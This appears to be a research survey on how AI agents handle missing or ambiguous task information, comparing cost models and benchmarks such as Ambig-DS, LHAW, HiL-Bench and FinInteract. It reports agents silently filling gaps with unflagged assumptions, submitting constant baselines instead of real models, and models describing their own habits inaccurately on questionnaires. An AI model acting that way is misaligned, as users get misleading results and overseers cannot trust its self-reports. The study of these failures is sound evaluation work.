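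Estimating w and L is a bigger difficulty for the agent. It can get some idea of w from the request and the data, but L depends on what the manager will do with the result. If the manager adds a sentence such as "we will send a discount to everyone on this list", the agent's estimate of the loss rises, and one definition may also become more likely.

When an agent asks also matters. The Ambig-DS runs took about an hour on average, so asking at the start rather than at the end can avoid spending another hour on a second run.

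### Stating an assumption or reporting several results

An agent can also choose a definition and tell the manager how to change it: "I counted customers as lost if they were inactive for 60 days. If you meant cancellations, tell me and I will redo the list." This overridable assumption costs the manager a few seconds of reading if the choice was right. If it was wrong, the cost depends on whether the manager notices:

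expected cost = r + w × (d × R + (1 − d) × L)

Here r is the cost of reading the sentence, d is the chance that the manager notices a wrong assumption before acting on it, and R is the cost of redoing the work. Suppose reading costs €1, redoing the work costs €20, and the manager notices a wrong assumption 90% of the time. For the campaign list, the expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4,000), or about €22.

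A third option is to run the analysis under both definitions. If a second run costs €20 and comparing the lists takes €5 of the manager's time, this option costs €25 regardless of how likely each definition is.

| What the agent does | What the user pays for | Cost for the campaign list |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses without saying so | the full loss whenever the guess is wrong | €200 |
| Asks and waits | an interruption and a delay | €15 |
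| States an overridable assumption | reading it, a new run if it is wrong, and the full loss if nobody notices | €22 |
| Reports both results | a second run and time to compare | €25 |

Asking is the best option here, but only by a small margin. If the manager noticed wrong assumptions more than about 93% of the time, stating the assumption would be better than asking. How the agent words the assumption and where it puts it therefore matter a great deal. An assumption in the first line of the report is harder to miss than one in a methods note. The agent can also put the definition in the column heading, so that the next analyst finds "inactive_60_days" in the database instead of "lost".

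The disclosure that Gomm and colleagues recommend works best when the user understands the choice. The manager will know whether inactive customers are the right ones, but may have no opinion on whether to use rank correlation. In that case, the agent should describe how the choice would change the result, not just name the method.

Reporting several results avoids that problem because the manager can look at the lists directly. In the six-customer example, C is on both lists, so the manager can act on C without choosing a definition. But the number of results grows quickly. Three open choices with two options each produce eight analyses, and a manager who receives eight lists still has most of the work to do.

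Bertran and colleagues argue for routinely reporting many analyses, because agents make analyses so easy to produce that a user can run dozens and publish the most convenient one. They want AI-generated analyses to come with the exact prompts and a specification curve, a chart that orders all the estimates by size and shows the choices behind each one.

Their argument relies on an experiment in which every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so the spread of results showed how much the method mattered. A curve that mixed different quantities would be misleading. If half the analyses counted cancellations and half counted inactive customers, the middle of the range would measure neither. An agent should first separate the results by framing and then, if the user needs it, show how much they vary by method within each framing. Publishing the prompt helps with both steps because readers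 can see what the user specified and what the agent had to decide.

Asking costs much more when nobody is available to reply. Suppose the agent is preparing the campaign list overnight and waiting until morning would cost €300 in lost sales. Asking would then be worse than guessing silently, but stating an assumption would still cost about €22. Reporting both lists would cost €25, or less if the computer would otherwise be idle. An agent working alone should therefore state its assumption, add the second list if it costs little to produce, and leave steps that are hard to undo, such as sending the discounts, until someone has read the report.

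### How agents handle missing information in everyday tasks

An agent can also combine these approaches, for instance by asking a question and continuing with the most likely interpretation while it waits. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' responses to missing information into five categories. The examples in the right-hand column apply these categories to the manager's request.

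| Response | The agent's reply to a request for "the customers we are about to lose" |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | asks which definition to use and produces no list until the manager answers |
| Proceeds and asks | delivers the list of cancellations and asks whether that is the right definition |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | delivers the list and says it assumed that lost means cancelled |
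| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | delivers the list as if the definition were settled |
| Omits dependent content | delivers a summary of the records, with no list and no explanation |

A judge chooses the category by finding the first missing fact that could change the result and looking at how the agent first responds to it. Song and colleagues used a language model as the judge and tested 18 models, which each attempted 86 everyday tasks three times. The tasks included travel planning, legal documents and business analysis. Another language model played the user and could answer questions.

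The larger GPT and Claude models usually stated their assumptions. Qwen and Google's models more often filled the gap without asking or saying so. To illustrate the possible harm, the researchers describe a traveller without a car who books accommodation from a plan and only then discovers that the plan depends on driving. The judge was a Qwen model, so bias towards its own family is unlikely to explain Qwen's poor results. Its labels are still approximate. Across all the behaviours in the study, it matched the majority of three human annotators in 84% of the cases where there was a majority, but the annotators were unanimous less than half the time.

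A user can't find out how an agent behaves just by asking it. When Song and colleagues gave 14 models a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, the models said in 62% of answers about missing information that they proceed and flag their assumptions. They did this in only 36% of the cases where information was missing. In 91% of answers about questions to the user, they said they ask both before and after delivering a first result, but they did so in 16% of runs.

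The 36% is far higher than the result on the Ambig-DS target tasks, where agents gave overridable assumptions at most 4% of the time, but the two figures measure different things. An assumption counts as flagged if the agent identifies it as an assumption, a placeholder or a source of uncertainty, even if the agent doesn't invite the user to change it. The models in the everyday tasks were also mostly newer, and they were talking to a simulated user instead of preparing a contest submission.

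### One question to an oracle

To test whether missing information caused the lower scores on ambiguous tasks, Stoisser and colleagues let the same five agents ask for it. Before modelling, each agent could look through the files but not train or test a model. It then had to write one question of at most 50 words, or the word NONE, and stop. Claude Haiku 4.6 acted as a clarification oracle, which knew the missing detail and gave it truthfully if the agent asked for it.

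The oracle was instructed to answer only what the agent literally asked, in one or two sentences, so an agent benefited only if it worked out what was missing. For example, the oracle would name the column to predict if asked, but an agent that asked how to group the rows was told only that. On the metric tasks, the oracle could explain the metric, whether higher scores were better and what form of output to submit. It gave a fixed refusal to requests for modelling advice.

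The table shows how much each agent's score rose compared with the ambiguous version without questions. The share of the loss recovered is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Agent | Gain on target tasks (95% interval) | Share of loss recovered, target tasks | Runs still on a wrong target | Gain on metric tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.28) | 89% | 2% | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) |
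| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.09) | 60% | 18% | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 83% | 4% | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.17) | 73% | 4% | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.29) | 69% | 24% | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) |

Under the cost rule, these gains estimate the average value of one question in points of score. On the metric tasks, every agent came within 0.01 of its score on the clear version. Changing the oracle made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent most closely related to the original oracle. When GPT-5.4 answered the questions instead, Haiku's gain was 0.18 rather than 0.20 on the target tasks and stayed at 0.03 on the metric tasks.

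Scores on the target tasks remained 0.02 to 0.09 below those on the clear versions. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, probably mainly because it still used a wrong target in 24% of runs. It averaged 0.70 with the right target and 0.15 with a wrong one. Since GPT-5.4 asked a question on 94% of the ambiguous target tasks when the prompt freely allowed it, most of these mistakes must have come after a question. It may have asked about something else, in which case the oracle would not have revealed the target. The remaining gap also limits how much of the original loss could be due to the anonymous column names. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the right target in 96% of runs and still scored 0.04 below its result on the clear version, so the missing names may have lowered its score slightly.

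On the metric tasks, asking a question reduced the share of runs in which the agent built a real model for the wrong objective to 3% or less for every agent. Abdication, where the agent submits a constant or copied baseline, fell clearly only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stoisser and colleagues describe the persistent abdication as a problem of weaker models. That fits GPT-5.4 Nano but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two strongest models in the test, which abdicated in 33% of runs with or without a question.

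These gains don't predict what would happen with real users, because the oracle was always available, knew the answer and told the truth. A real manager might reply the next day, misunderstand the question or settle on a different definition later, as CarCorp's staff did.

In their discussion, Stoisser and colleagues call the oracle result an upper bound on the performance that clarification could recover. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that a longer conversation could recover more. A coworker who was asked an off-topic question about grouping rows might add, "By the way, you should be predicting val_1." The oracle could not volunteer this, and the agent could not ask a second question. GPT-5.4 still used a wrong target in 24% of its runs, so there was room for improvement.

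### How often agents asked under two prompts

An agent that asks about every task would also do well if the oracle answered without a penalty. Stoisser and colleagues therefore let the agent ask on clear tasks too, and compared two prompts. The permissive prompt let the agent ask one question or write NONE. The conservative prompt added that the agent should ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and that needless questions would bring a penalty.

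They combine the results in a measure called CalibScore:

CalibScore = 2 × A × (1 − F) / (A + (1 − F))

CalibScore measures whether an agent asks on ambiguous tasks and not on clear ones. If A is the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asks, and F is the share of clear tasks on which it asks, the score is the harmonic mean of A and 1 − F. An agent that always asks or never asks gets 0. Under the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 70% of the ambiguous metric tasks and none of the clear ones, so its CalibScore is 2 × 0.70 × 1 / (0.70 + 1), or 0.82.

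| Agent and prompt | Target tasks: asked if ambiguous | Target tasks: asked if clear | Target tasks: CalibScore | Metric tasks: asked if ambiguous | Metric tasks: asked if clear | Metric tasks: CalibScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, permissive | 98% | 88% | 0.21 | 95% | 95% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, conservative | 96% | 2% | 0.97 | 16% | 5% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, permissive | 100% | 98% | 0.04 | 79% | 87% | 0.22 |
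| GPT-5.4 Nano, conservative | 51% | 8% | 0.66 | 0% | 5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, permissive | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, conservative | 67% | 2% | 0.80 | 5% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, permissive | 98% | 51% | 0.65 | 100% | 33% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conservative | 94% | 0% | 0.97 | 70% | 0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4, permissive | 94% | 65% | 0.51 | 100% | 87% | 0.23 |
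| GPT-5.4, conservative | 33% | 4% | 0.49 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Under the permissive prompt, most agents asked a question almost every time, but few of their questions on clear tasks pointed to a real gap. A language model sorted the needless questions into three kinds: questions about the user's taste, questions the prompt had already answered, and requests for help the oracle could not give, such as modelling advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about taste in 88% of its runs on the clear target tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked for help the oracle could not give in 85% of its runs on the clear metric tasks. The agents may have interpreted permission to ask a question as a hint that they should ask one.

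The conservative prompt nearly eliminated needless questions, but its effect on useful ones differed between the suites. On the target tasks, every agent still asked far more often when the target was missing than when it was clear. GPT-5.4 asked least, on a third of the ambiguous tasks, even though it had one of the two largest gains from the oracle. On the metric tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano never asked when the metric was missing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked just as rarely when it was missing as when it was not.

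When agents asked no questions on the metric tasks, their traces contained almost no sign that they had noticed the missing metric, so their silence was probably not a deliberate choice. Choosing not to ask could still have been sensible. A question was worth only about 0.04 to GPT-5.4, and the conservative prompt did not specify the size of the penalty, so an agent that expected a penalty of 0.05 would have been right not to ask.

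### Whether any agent is calibrated

An agent is calibrated in this sense if it asks when the answer would change the work and doesn't ask when the task is already clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro did both on the target tasks, contrary to Stoisser and colleagues' statement in their introduction that no combination of model and prompt did. Under the conservative prompt, it asked on 48 of the 51 ambiguous tasks (94%) and on none of the clear ones. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well, with 96% and 2%.

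Their results do support a narrower claim made later in the paper, that no combination was well calibrated on both suites. But even that claim depends on what score counts as good calibration, which the paper doesn't define. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.97 on the target tasks and 0.82 on the metric tasks. It never asked needlessly, but it failed to ask in 6% of the tasks with a missing target and 30% of those with a missing metric. A score of 0.82 might satisfy someone who mainly wants to avoid interruptions, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the agent to catch nearly every gap.

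Gemini 3.1 Pro's result also casts doubt on the paper's explanation that agents cannot reliably detect missing information and that no prompt can make up for this. In the runs without questions, none of its traces on the metric tasks showed any awareness that the metric was missing. With the conservative prompt, it asked about the gap on 70% of the same tasks. It was able to detect the gap, but used that ability only when its instructions made it decide whether to ask. A developer could easily require that decision before every modelling job. The paper's explanation fits the other four agents' results on the metric tasks better. Under the permissive prompt, GPT-5.4 Nano even asked more often when the metric was stated than when it was missing.

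Instructions may have less effect when the agent has no separate step for asking. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to handle missing information in whichever way they used least. The larger model did so in 11.6% of runs, up from 1.6%, while the smaller one stayed at 1.6%. Both models readily filled their answers with decorative symbols on request. A general instruction is easy to overlook in the middle of a task, whereas the Ambig-DS agents had to write either a question or NONE before they could continue. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that step.

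### What CalibScore leaves out

CalibScore counts any question as asking, regardless of its topic. Under the conservative prompt, Gemini 3 Flash asked on 16% of the ambiguous metric tasks, but half of those questions were on the wrong topic and earned the same credit as questions about the metric. On the clear tasks, CalibScore treats every question as needless, even Gemini 3.1 Pro's few questions about real gaps in the original contest descriptions.

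CalibScore also leaves out what questions and mistakes cost, and how often requests are ambiguous. Two cells in the table have the same CalibScore of 0.80, but in one the agent asks on 100% of ambiguous tasks and 33% of clear ones, and in the other it asks on 67% and 2%. Suppose a manager makes 100 requests, 10 of them ambiguous, and each question costs €15 and resolves any ambiguity. The next table shows the total cost of questions and mistakes if a missed ambiguity costs €200 on average, as for the campaign list, or €5, as for the chart.

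| How often the agent asks | CalibScore | Total cost at €200 per missed ambiguity | Total cost at €5 per missed ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if ambiguous, 33% if clear | 0.80 | €596 | €596 |
| 67% if ambiguous, 2% if clear | 0.80 | €788 | €144 |
| Never | 0.00 | €2,000 | €50 |

The agent that asks more is the better choice only when mistakes do enough harm to justify the extra questions. For the charts, an agent that never asks is the best choice, even though its CalibScore is zero. It would still score zero if it stated an assumption the user could override in every report, because CalibScore gives no credit for any response to ambiguity except a question.

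## Other ways to test whether agents notice missing information

In Ambig-DS, a reviewer judges whether the missing target or metric matters. Other researchers have tested this by running agents on the edited task, by checking that nobody can solve it without the missing information, or by collecting material that already left choices open. Their tasks range from office work to company accounts, so they also help show whether agents fail to ask only in data-science contests.

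### Removing details and counting failures

*LHAW*, from the data company Scale AI, contains 285 edited tasks based on three benchmarks of office work, code repair and the use of software tools. A language model first splits each original prompt into short pieces of information and sorts them into four kinds. The goal is what to produce, a constraint is a rule or threshold, an input is a file or data source, and context is background such as company jargon. The model then deletes one or two pieces, and agents attempt the edited task several times. The results of those runs determine its label:

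- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** every run reaches the same successful end state.

A deletion can also create a different task that is clear. If "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", agents will reliably return a list that the original scoring program rejects, even though they followed the new prompt correctly. The researchers use a language model to look for such cases and remove them.

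Running the agents guards against deletions that look more serious than they are. In one example, the original task is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The edited prompt omits the calculation but still specifies a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The agent is supposed to ask what calculation to perform, but most people could work that out from the "Total Earnings" heading.

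### Labels that depend on the agent

The code-repair results show how much these labels can depend on the agents tested. The table covers the 31 code-repair tasks that *LHAW* labels outcome-critical. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Original prompt | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 26% | 52% |
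| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed nearly half of these tasks without the missing details. GPT-5.2 failed them all but passed every task labelled divergent or benign. If GPT-5.2's own runs had set the labels, exactly this pattern would result, and its score of zero would reflect how the tasks were sorted rather than anything about the model.

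Chance may also explain some of GPT-5.2's jump from 0% to 71%. An agent with a 40% chance of solving an edited task on each attempt would fail three times in a row 22% of the time, and the task would then count as outcome-critical. On three new attempts, the same agent would solve it at least once 78% of the time without any new information. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its code-repair runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained almost nothing.

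The labels are more reliable on the tool-use tasks, where no model passed more than 14% of the 50 outcome-critical tasks without asking, although each had passed at least 87% of the original versions. When GPT-5.2 could ask, it passed about three-quarters. A label that holds for five models from three companies is better evidence about the task than one that holds for a single model, but a future agent that searches its surroundings more thoroughly could still find the deleted detail.

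Agents asked for missing information much less often on code tasks than on tool-use tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its tool-use runs and in none of its code-repair runs. The code may offer so many plausible ways forward that the agent doesn't get stuck, as can happen when the metric is missing in Ambig-DS.

GPT-5.2 asked often but not very selectively. On the office tasks, it asked in 74% of runs when the missing detail was outcome-critical and in 58% when it was benign. Instructions about the user also affect how often an agent asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 tool-use runs when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting for questions, but 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Asking raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so with the busy executive it got about two-thirds of the gain from fewer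 than half the questions.

### Vague details and absent ones

*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, has 48 tasks, each with a clear version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, for instance, the agent is asked for a line count in the clear version and a suitable summary in the ambiguous one, while the version with a missing goal names the file but doesn't say what to do with it. The benchmark keeps all versions rather than sorting tasks by their results, and it measures the effect of each kind of gap by the average drop in performance from the clear version.

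The researchers tested five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the input it receives. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They gave separate scores for whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it obeyed the constraints.

| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Both | Both, estimated with questions answered |
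|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero in the last row shows how much harm an unstated rule can do, but it doesn't show that the agents were careless. The prompt no longer mentions the constraint, but the scoring program still enforces it, and the researchers supplied tools that break it. An agent could fail by using a tool that nobody had told it to avoid.

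Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that stopped to ask had not finished. To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers used the following formula:

estimated success = average over runs of [(1 − C) × J + C × F]

C is 1 if the agent asked a question in that run and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the clear version. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten runs, asks a question in three of the eight failed runs, and succeeds 80% of the time on the clear version. Its estimated success rate rises from 20% to (2 + 3 × 0.8) / 10, or 44%.

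The formula assumes that an agent gets all the missing information by asking any question, even one about something else. Agents in Ambig-DS sometimes chose a wrong target even with an oracle, so these estimates are probably too high. They are more useful for comparing the rows. Answers would have added 24 points when the goal was missing but fewer than 7 when it was ambiguous. This difference seems to be mostly because agents asked more often when the goal was missing.

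*LHAW* provides some support for this explanation. On the office tasks, it compared deleting a detail with replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of the tasks after a deletion but only 19.2% with a vague phrase. *LHAW* suggests that a vague phrase encourages the agent to make a wrong assumption confidently, while the agent may notice that a deleted detail is missing.

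The two benchmarks seem to disagree because agents in AM-Bench succeeded more often with ambiguous details than with missing ones, but vague phrases differ in how much information they carry. "A suitable summary" still narrows down the goal, whereas "the file" gives the agent no more information than a deletion would. A vague phrase seems to do the most harm when it replaces a detail without giving any information about it. The ambiguous prompts for the Ambig-DS metric tasks use such a phrase, "a standard evaluation procedure", and no agent said in its trace that the metric was missing.

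The harness also affects how often an agent asks. In AM-Bench's incomplete versions, models running in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Testing a model only in NullClaw might therefore make it seem unusually willing to ask. The ranking of models also changed when information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on clear tasks but ranked fourth and fifth out of five on incomplete ones.

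### Tasks that nobody can solve without asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set a stricter standard for showing that a gap matters. They took software and database tasks from existing benchmarks, and trained annotators added three to five gaps to each, called blockers. A task had to pass two tests:

1. **Necessity:** without a way to ask, the reference models solve it at most 5% of the time.
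2. **Sufficiency:** with every answer supplied, at least one model solves it close to 90% of the time.

The necessity test excludes gaps that an agent can fill by guessing or searching, and the sufficiency test excludes tasks that are too hard even when everything is clear. A failure on the remaining tasks is much easier to interpret than a low score alone, because the agent could have done the work if it had the missing information.

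Half of the 300 tasks require a database query, and their blockers resemble those a data-science agent meets. One question is about the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing but doesn't define "quick". Another is about "overcrowded" schools, a term that neither the question nor the database defines. The analyst has to turn each of these ordinary words into a rule, as with "lost" in the manager's request.

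The table gives the results for the 150 database tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a blocker.

| Model | Solved with all answers supplied | Solved when the agent has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
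| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, the best agent solved only 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information, and no agent asked about more than 37% of the blockers.

These low solution rates understate how often agents notice any one blocker, because an agent needs the answer to every blocker to solve a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would ask about all four in only 14% of runs. It would do so at least once in three runs for 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it actually solved. The same calculation gives under 1% for GPT-5.4, far below its actual 17.3%, so GPT-5.4 probably tends to ask about nearly all the blockers in a task or hardly any.

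Gemini 3.1 Pro also asked about missing targets far more often than GPT-5.4 did under the conservative prompt in Ambig-DS. The two benchmarks leave out different information and use different prompts, so this suggests that agents that ask more readily in one kind of data task also do so in another.

Trinh and colleagues score agents with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five blockers would have 80% recall and 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Unlike CalibScore, Ask-F1 gives no credit for a question on the wrong topic. But every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when a task is clear.

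That limits what their training experiment can show. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, by rewarding questions that addressed a blocker and slightly penalizing those that didn't. The model's questions improved, and training on either database or software tasks also helped with the other kind. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. But it could also have learned that tasks of this kind always contain gaps worth asking about. Testing it on clear tasks would help separate the two explanations.

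In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions after reading only the task description. Its recall on the database tasks fell from 61% to 11%. Most blockers appear only when the agent explores the data, so a benchmark that allows questions only before the agent opens any files would badly underestimate its ability to find them.

### Instructions that people wrote for other people

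For *PrepBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for existing gaps in task instructions, whereas annotators planted the gaps in HiL-Bench. The 306 tasks come from Preppin' Data, a weekly series of exercises for users of the data-preparation program Tableau Prep. Each exercise includes untidy tables, instructions and the expected result. The instructions are closer to real requests than edited prompts are, though they were written for practice rather than to get a job done.

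To find the ambiguities, Xu and colleagues first produced code that turned the input tables into the expected result. They then compared the code with the instructions to see which choices in the code the instructions had left open. Nearly half of the ambiguities concerned rules that don't cover every case. Suppose a shop charges €5 to ship fragile items and €3 to ship orders of €100 or more. These rules don't settle the shipping charge for a fragile order worth €120 or an ordinary one worth €60. Other ambiguities are closer to the choice of a target, such as whether "average price" means a simple average or one weighted by quantity.

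GPT-5.1-Codex produced the expected tables for about 29% of the original instructions, 55% when it could ask questions, and 85% when the request was rewritten to spell everything out. Asking questions therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the original and rewritten requests. All ten models did better when they could ask questions, by 4 to 28 points. The quality of the questions mattered more than the number. DevStral 2 used over 95% of the questions it was allowed and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25. The agents were worst at noticing when it was unclear which columns to use to combine tables, and choosing the wrong ones can affect every later step.

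The 85% figure probably overstates how well GPT-5.1-Codex performs. Xu and colleagues accepted a rewritten request immediately if that same model could reproduce the expected tables from it. If it could not, they inspected the failure and revised the text if it was still unclear. The rewritten requests were therefore partly fitted to the model that scored highest on them. They also draw on the reference code, so besides resolving the ambiguities, they may help agents with the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not used in this check, scored 52% with questions and 70% with the rewritten requests.

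PrepBench accepts only the expected result, so it also enforces some method choices that a real user might leave to the agent, such as which of two duplicate records to keep when they differ only in an unneeded field.

### Two correct figures for Meta's operating income

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) looks for ambiguity in the reports that companies file with regulators. One of its 173 questions is "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" Meta's report for 2023 gives more than one answer. The whole company earned $46.75 billion, while its Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook and Instagram, earned $62.87 billion. The company's figure is lower because its other segment, which develops virtual-reality products, lost about $16.1 billion.

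An analyst valuing the company needs the $46.75 billion figure, while one assessing the advertising business might want the $62.87 billion figure. Both are in the filing, so checking the source wouldn't reveal that an agent had chosen the wrong one. Wang and colleagues store a line of hidden context that specifies results for the total company, which makes $46.75 billion the intended answer. They record $62.87 billion as the default, the answer a non-expert would assume.

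The example is weak because most people who ask about Meta's operating income probably mean the whole company. An agent that reported $46.75 billion without asking would be right and have good reason to be confident. The software company Workday is a better example. Its operating income grew by 126.8% under standard accounting rules and by 26% on the company's adjusted measure, and the question doesn't specify which figure the user wants.

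The figures come from real filings, but GPT-5 invented the questions. A checking step then rejected any question if a model without the hidden context reached both the intended reading and the intended answer in at least two of ten attempts. This step resembles the necessity test in HiL-Bench. Because it removes questions whose intended reading is easy to guess, agents that don't ask are bound to score badly on the rest.

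An agent could ask a simulated user only yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often four models gave the intended figure.

| Model | With the relevant passage | With the passage and questions | With the intended reading supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-35B became less accurate when they could ask the user questions. GPT-4o usually noticed the ambiguity, asking in 99% of its runs, but in 87% of its errors it refused to commit to a figure even after the user had replied, for instance by asking again for the exact period. This failure, which Wang and colleagues found, hardly appears in Ambig-DS, where most agents used the oracle's answer once they had it. An oracle that names the column to predict leaves the agent little more to do,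 but a user's "no" rules out only one reading.

The scores also reflect failures unrelated to choosing between the two readings. With the passage but no questions, GPT-5 gave the intended figure 6.4% of the time and the default 10.4%, so about 83% of its responses gave neither. GPT-4o gave neither about half the time. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o would have scored 37.0%, three times its actual score, if the default had been the accepted answer. This supports their warning about benchmarks that accept only one answer, though the checking step probably made the gap larger than it would be for ordinary questions.

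People found the task difficult too. Two annotators with financial training answered 50 of the questions. They saw a passage containing both figures and could ask one yes-or-no question, and they gave the intended figure 30% of the time. Choosing between the two figures at random would give 50%. In a separate exercise, five annotators read the questions and passages without the hidden context. They picked the default 66% of the time and reported noticing a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases.

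Wang and colleagues present the 30% as an upper bound on performance under realistic conditions. But it comes from only 50 questions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 44% in a trial of the same size. The human results are better evidence that trained readers can miss an ambiguity in a question that looks clear, which makes it less surprising that agents miss such ambiguities too.

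### Newer models and users with their own wording

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks such as comparing products or sending a job offer. GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the user. It received the original instruction and a personal profile, and rewrote the request as the person in the profile might phrase it. An older user with little technical knowledge might describe the goal loosely, leave out a requirement or ask the agent to confirm the price before sending anything. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions.

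On average, agents met 69% of the original requirements when they received the original instruction and 44% when they received a rewritten one. Every model's score fell, by 28% to 45% in relative terms. Agents could have recovered some of the missing details by asking, but they asked only 609 questions across 3,330 runs. About 146 of those questions (24%) concerned a requirement that the user had left out. The others may still have been useful, since an agent might reasonably ask for permission before spending the user's money.

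Li and colleagues tried showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile and requiring it to ask a question before starting, but neither was enough to recover the loss. A compulsory question helps only if the agent can identify what to ask about. In Ambig-DS, an agent that opened the file could see two unexplained columns, but an unmentioned requirement on a website may leave no visible trace.

Missing information explains only part of the drop. In 60% of the cases where the score fell short, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but still got a requirement wrong. In another 11%, the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, and the scoring program counted stopping as a failure. In one such case, an agent prepared a job offer but didn't send it because the user wanted to check it first, and the simulated user rated the result 5 out of 5. A benchmark that takes its intended framing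 from the original instruction can therefore penalise an agent for doing what the user asked.

### What simulated users can replace

All these benchmarks except AM-Bench, where agents got no replies, use a language model to play the user. The rules for that model differ between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of the simulated user's answers | Response to a question about something else |
|---|---|---|
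| *LHAW* | the original prompt and the deleted details | tells the agent to use its best judgement |
| HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues | a fixed list of blockers and answers | returns the words "irrelevant question" |
| PrepBench, Xu and colleagues | a list of ambiguities, then the reference code | answers from the code if the question is specific, otherwise refuses |
| FinInteract, Wang and colleagues | one line of hidden context | can reply "I don't know" |
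| PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues | the original instruction and a personal profile | answers in character |

A simulated user works well for showing that a particular piece of information makes a difference. Researchers can give every agent access to the same knowledge, repeat the test thousands of times, and compare the results with and without answers. HiL-Bench makes this comparison especially clean because its answers are fixed, so an agent can't benefit from a simulated user who reveals more than the agent asked for.

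The same strictness penalises questions that would work well with a person. The subscription company's manager may not have thought about whether "lost" means cancelled or inactive, so a good analyst might ask, "What will you do with the list?", which the manager could answer more easily. If the manager says finance needs it for a revenue forecast, the analyst can work out the definition. A simulated user that only recognises questions about the definition would probably call this one irrelevant, and the agent would lose credit for asking it.

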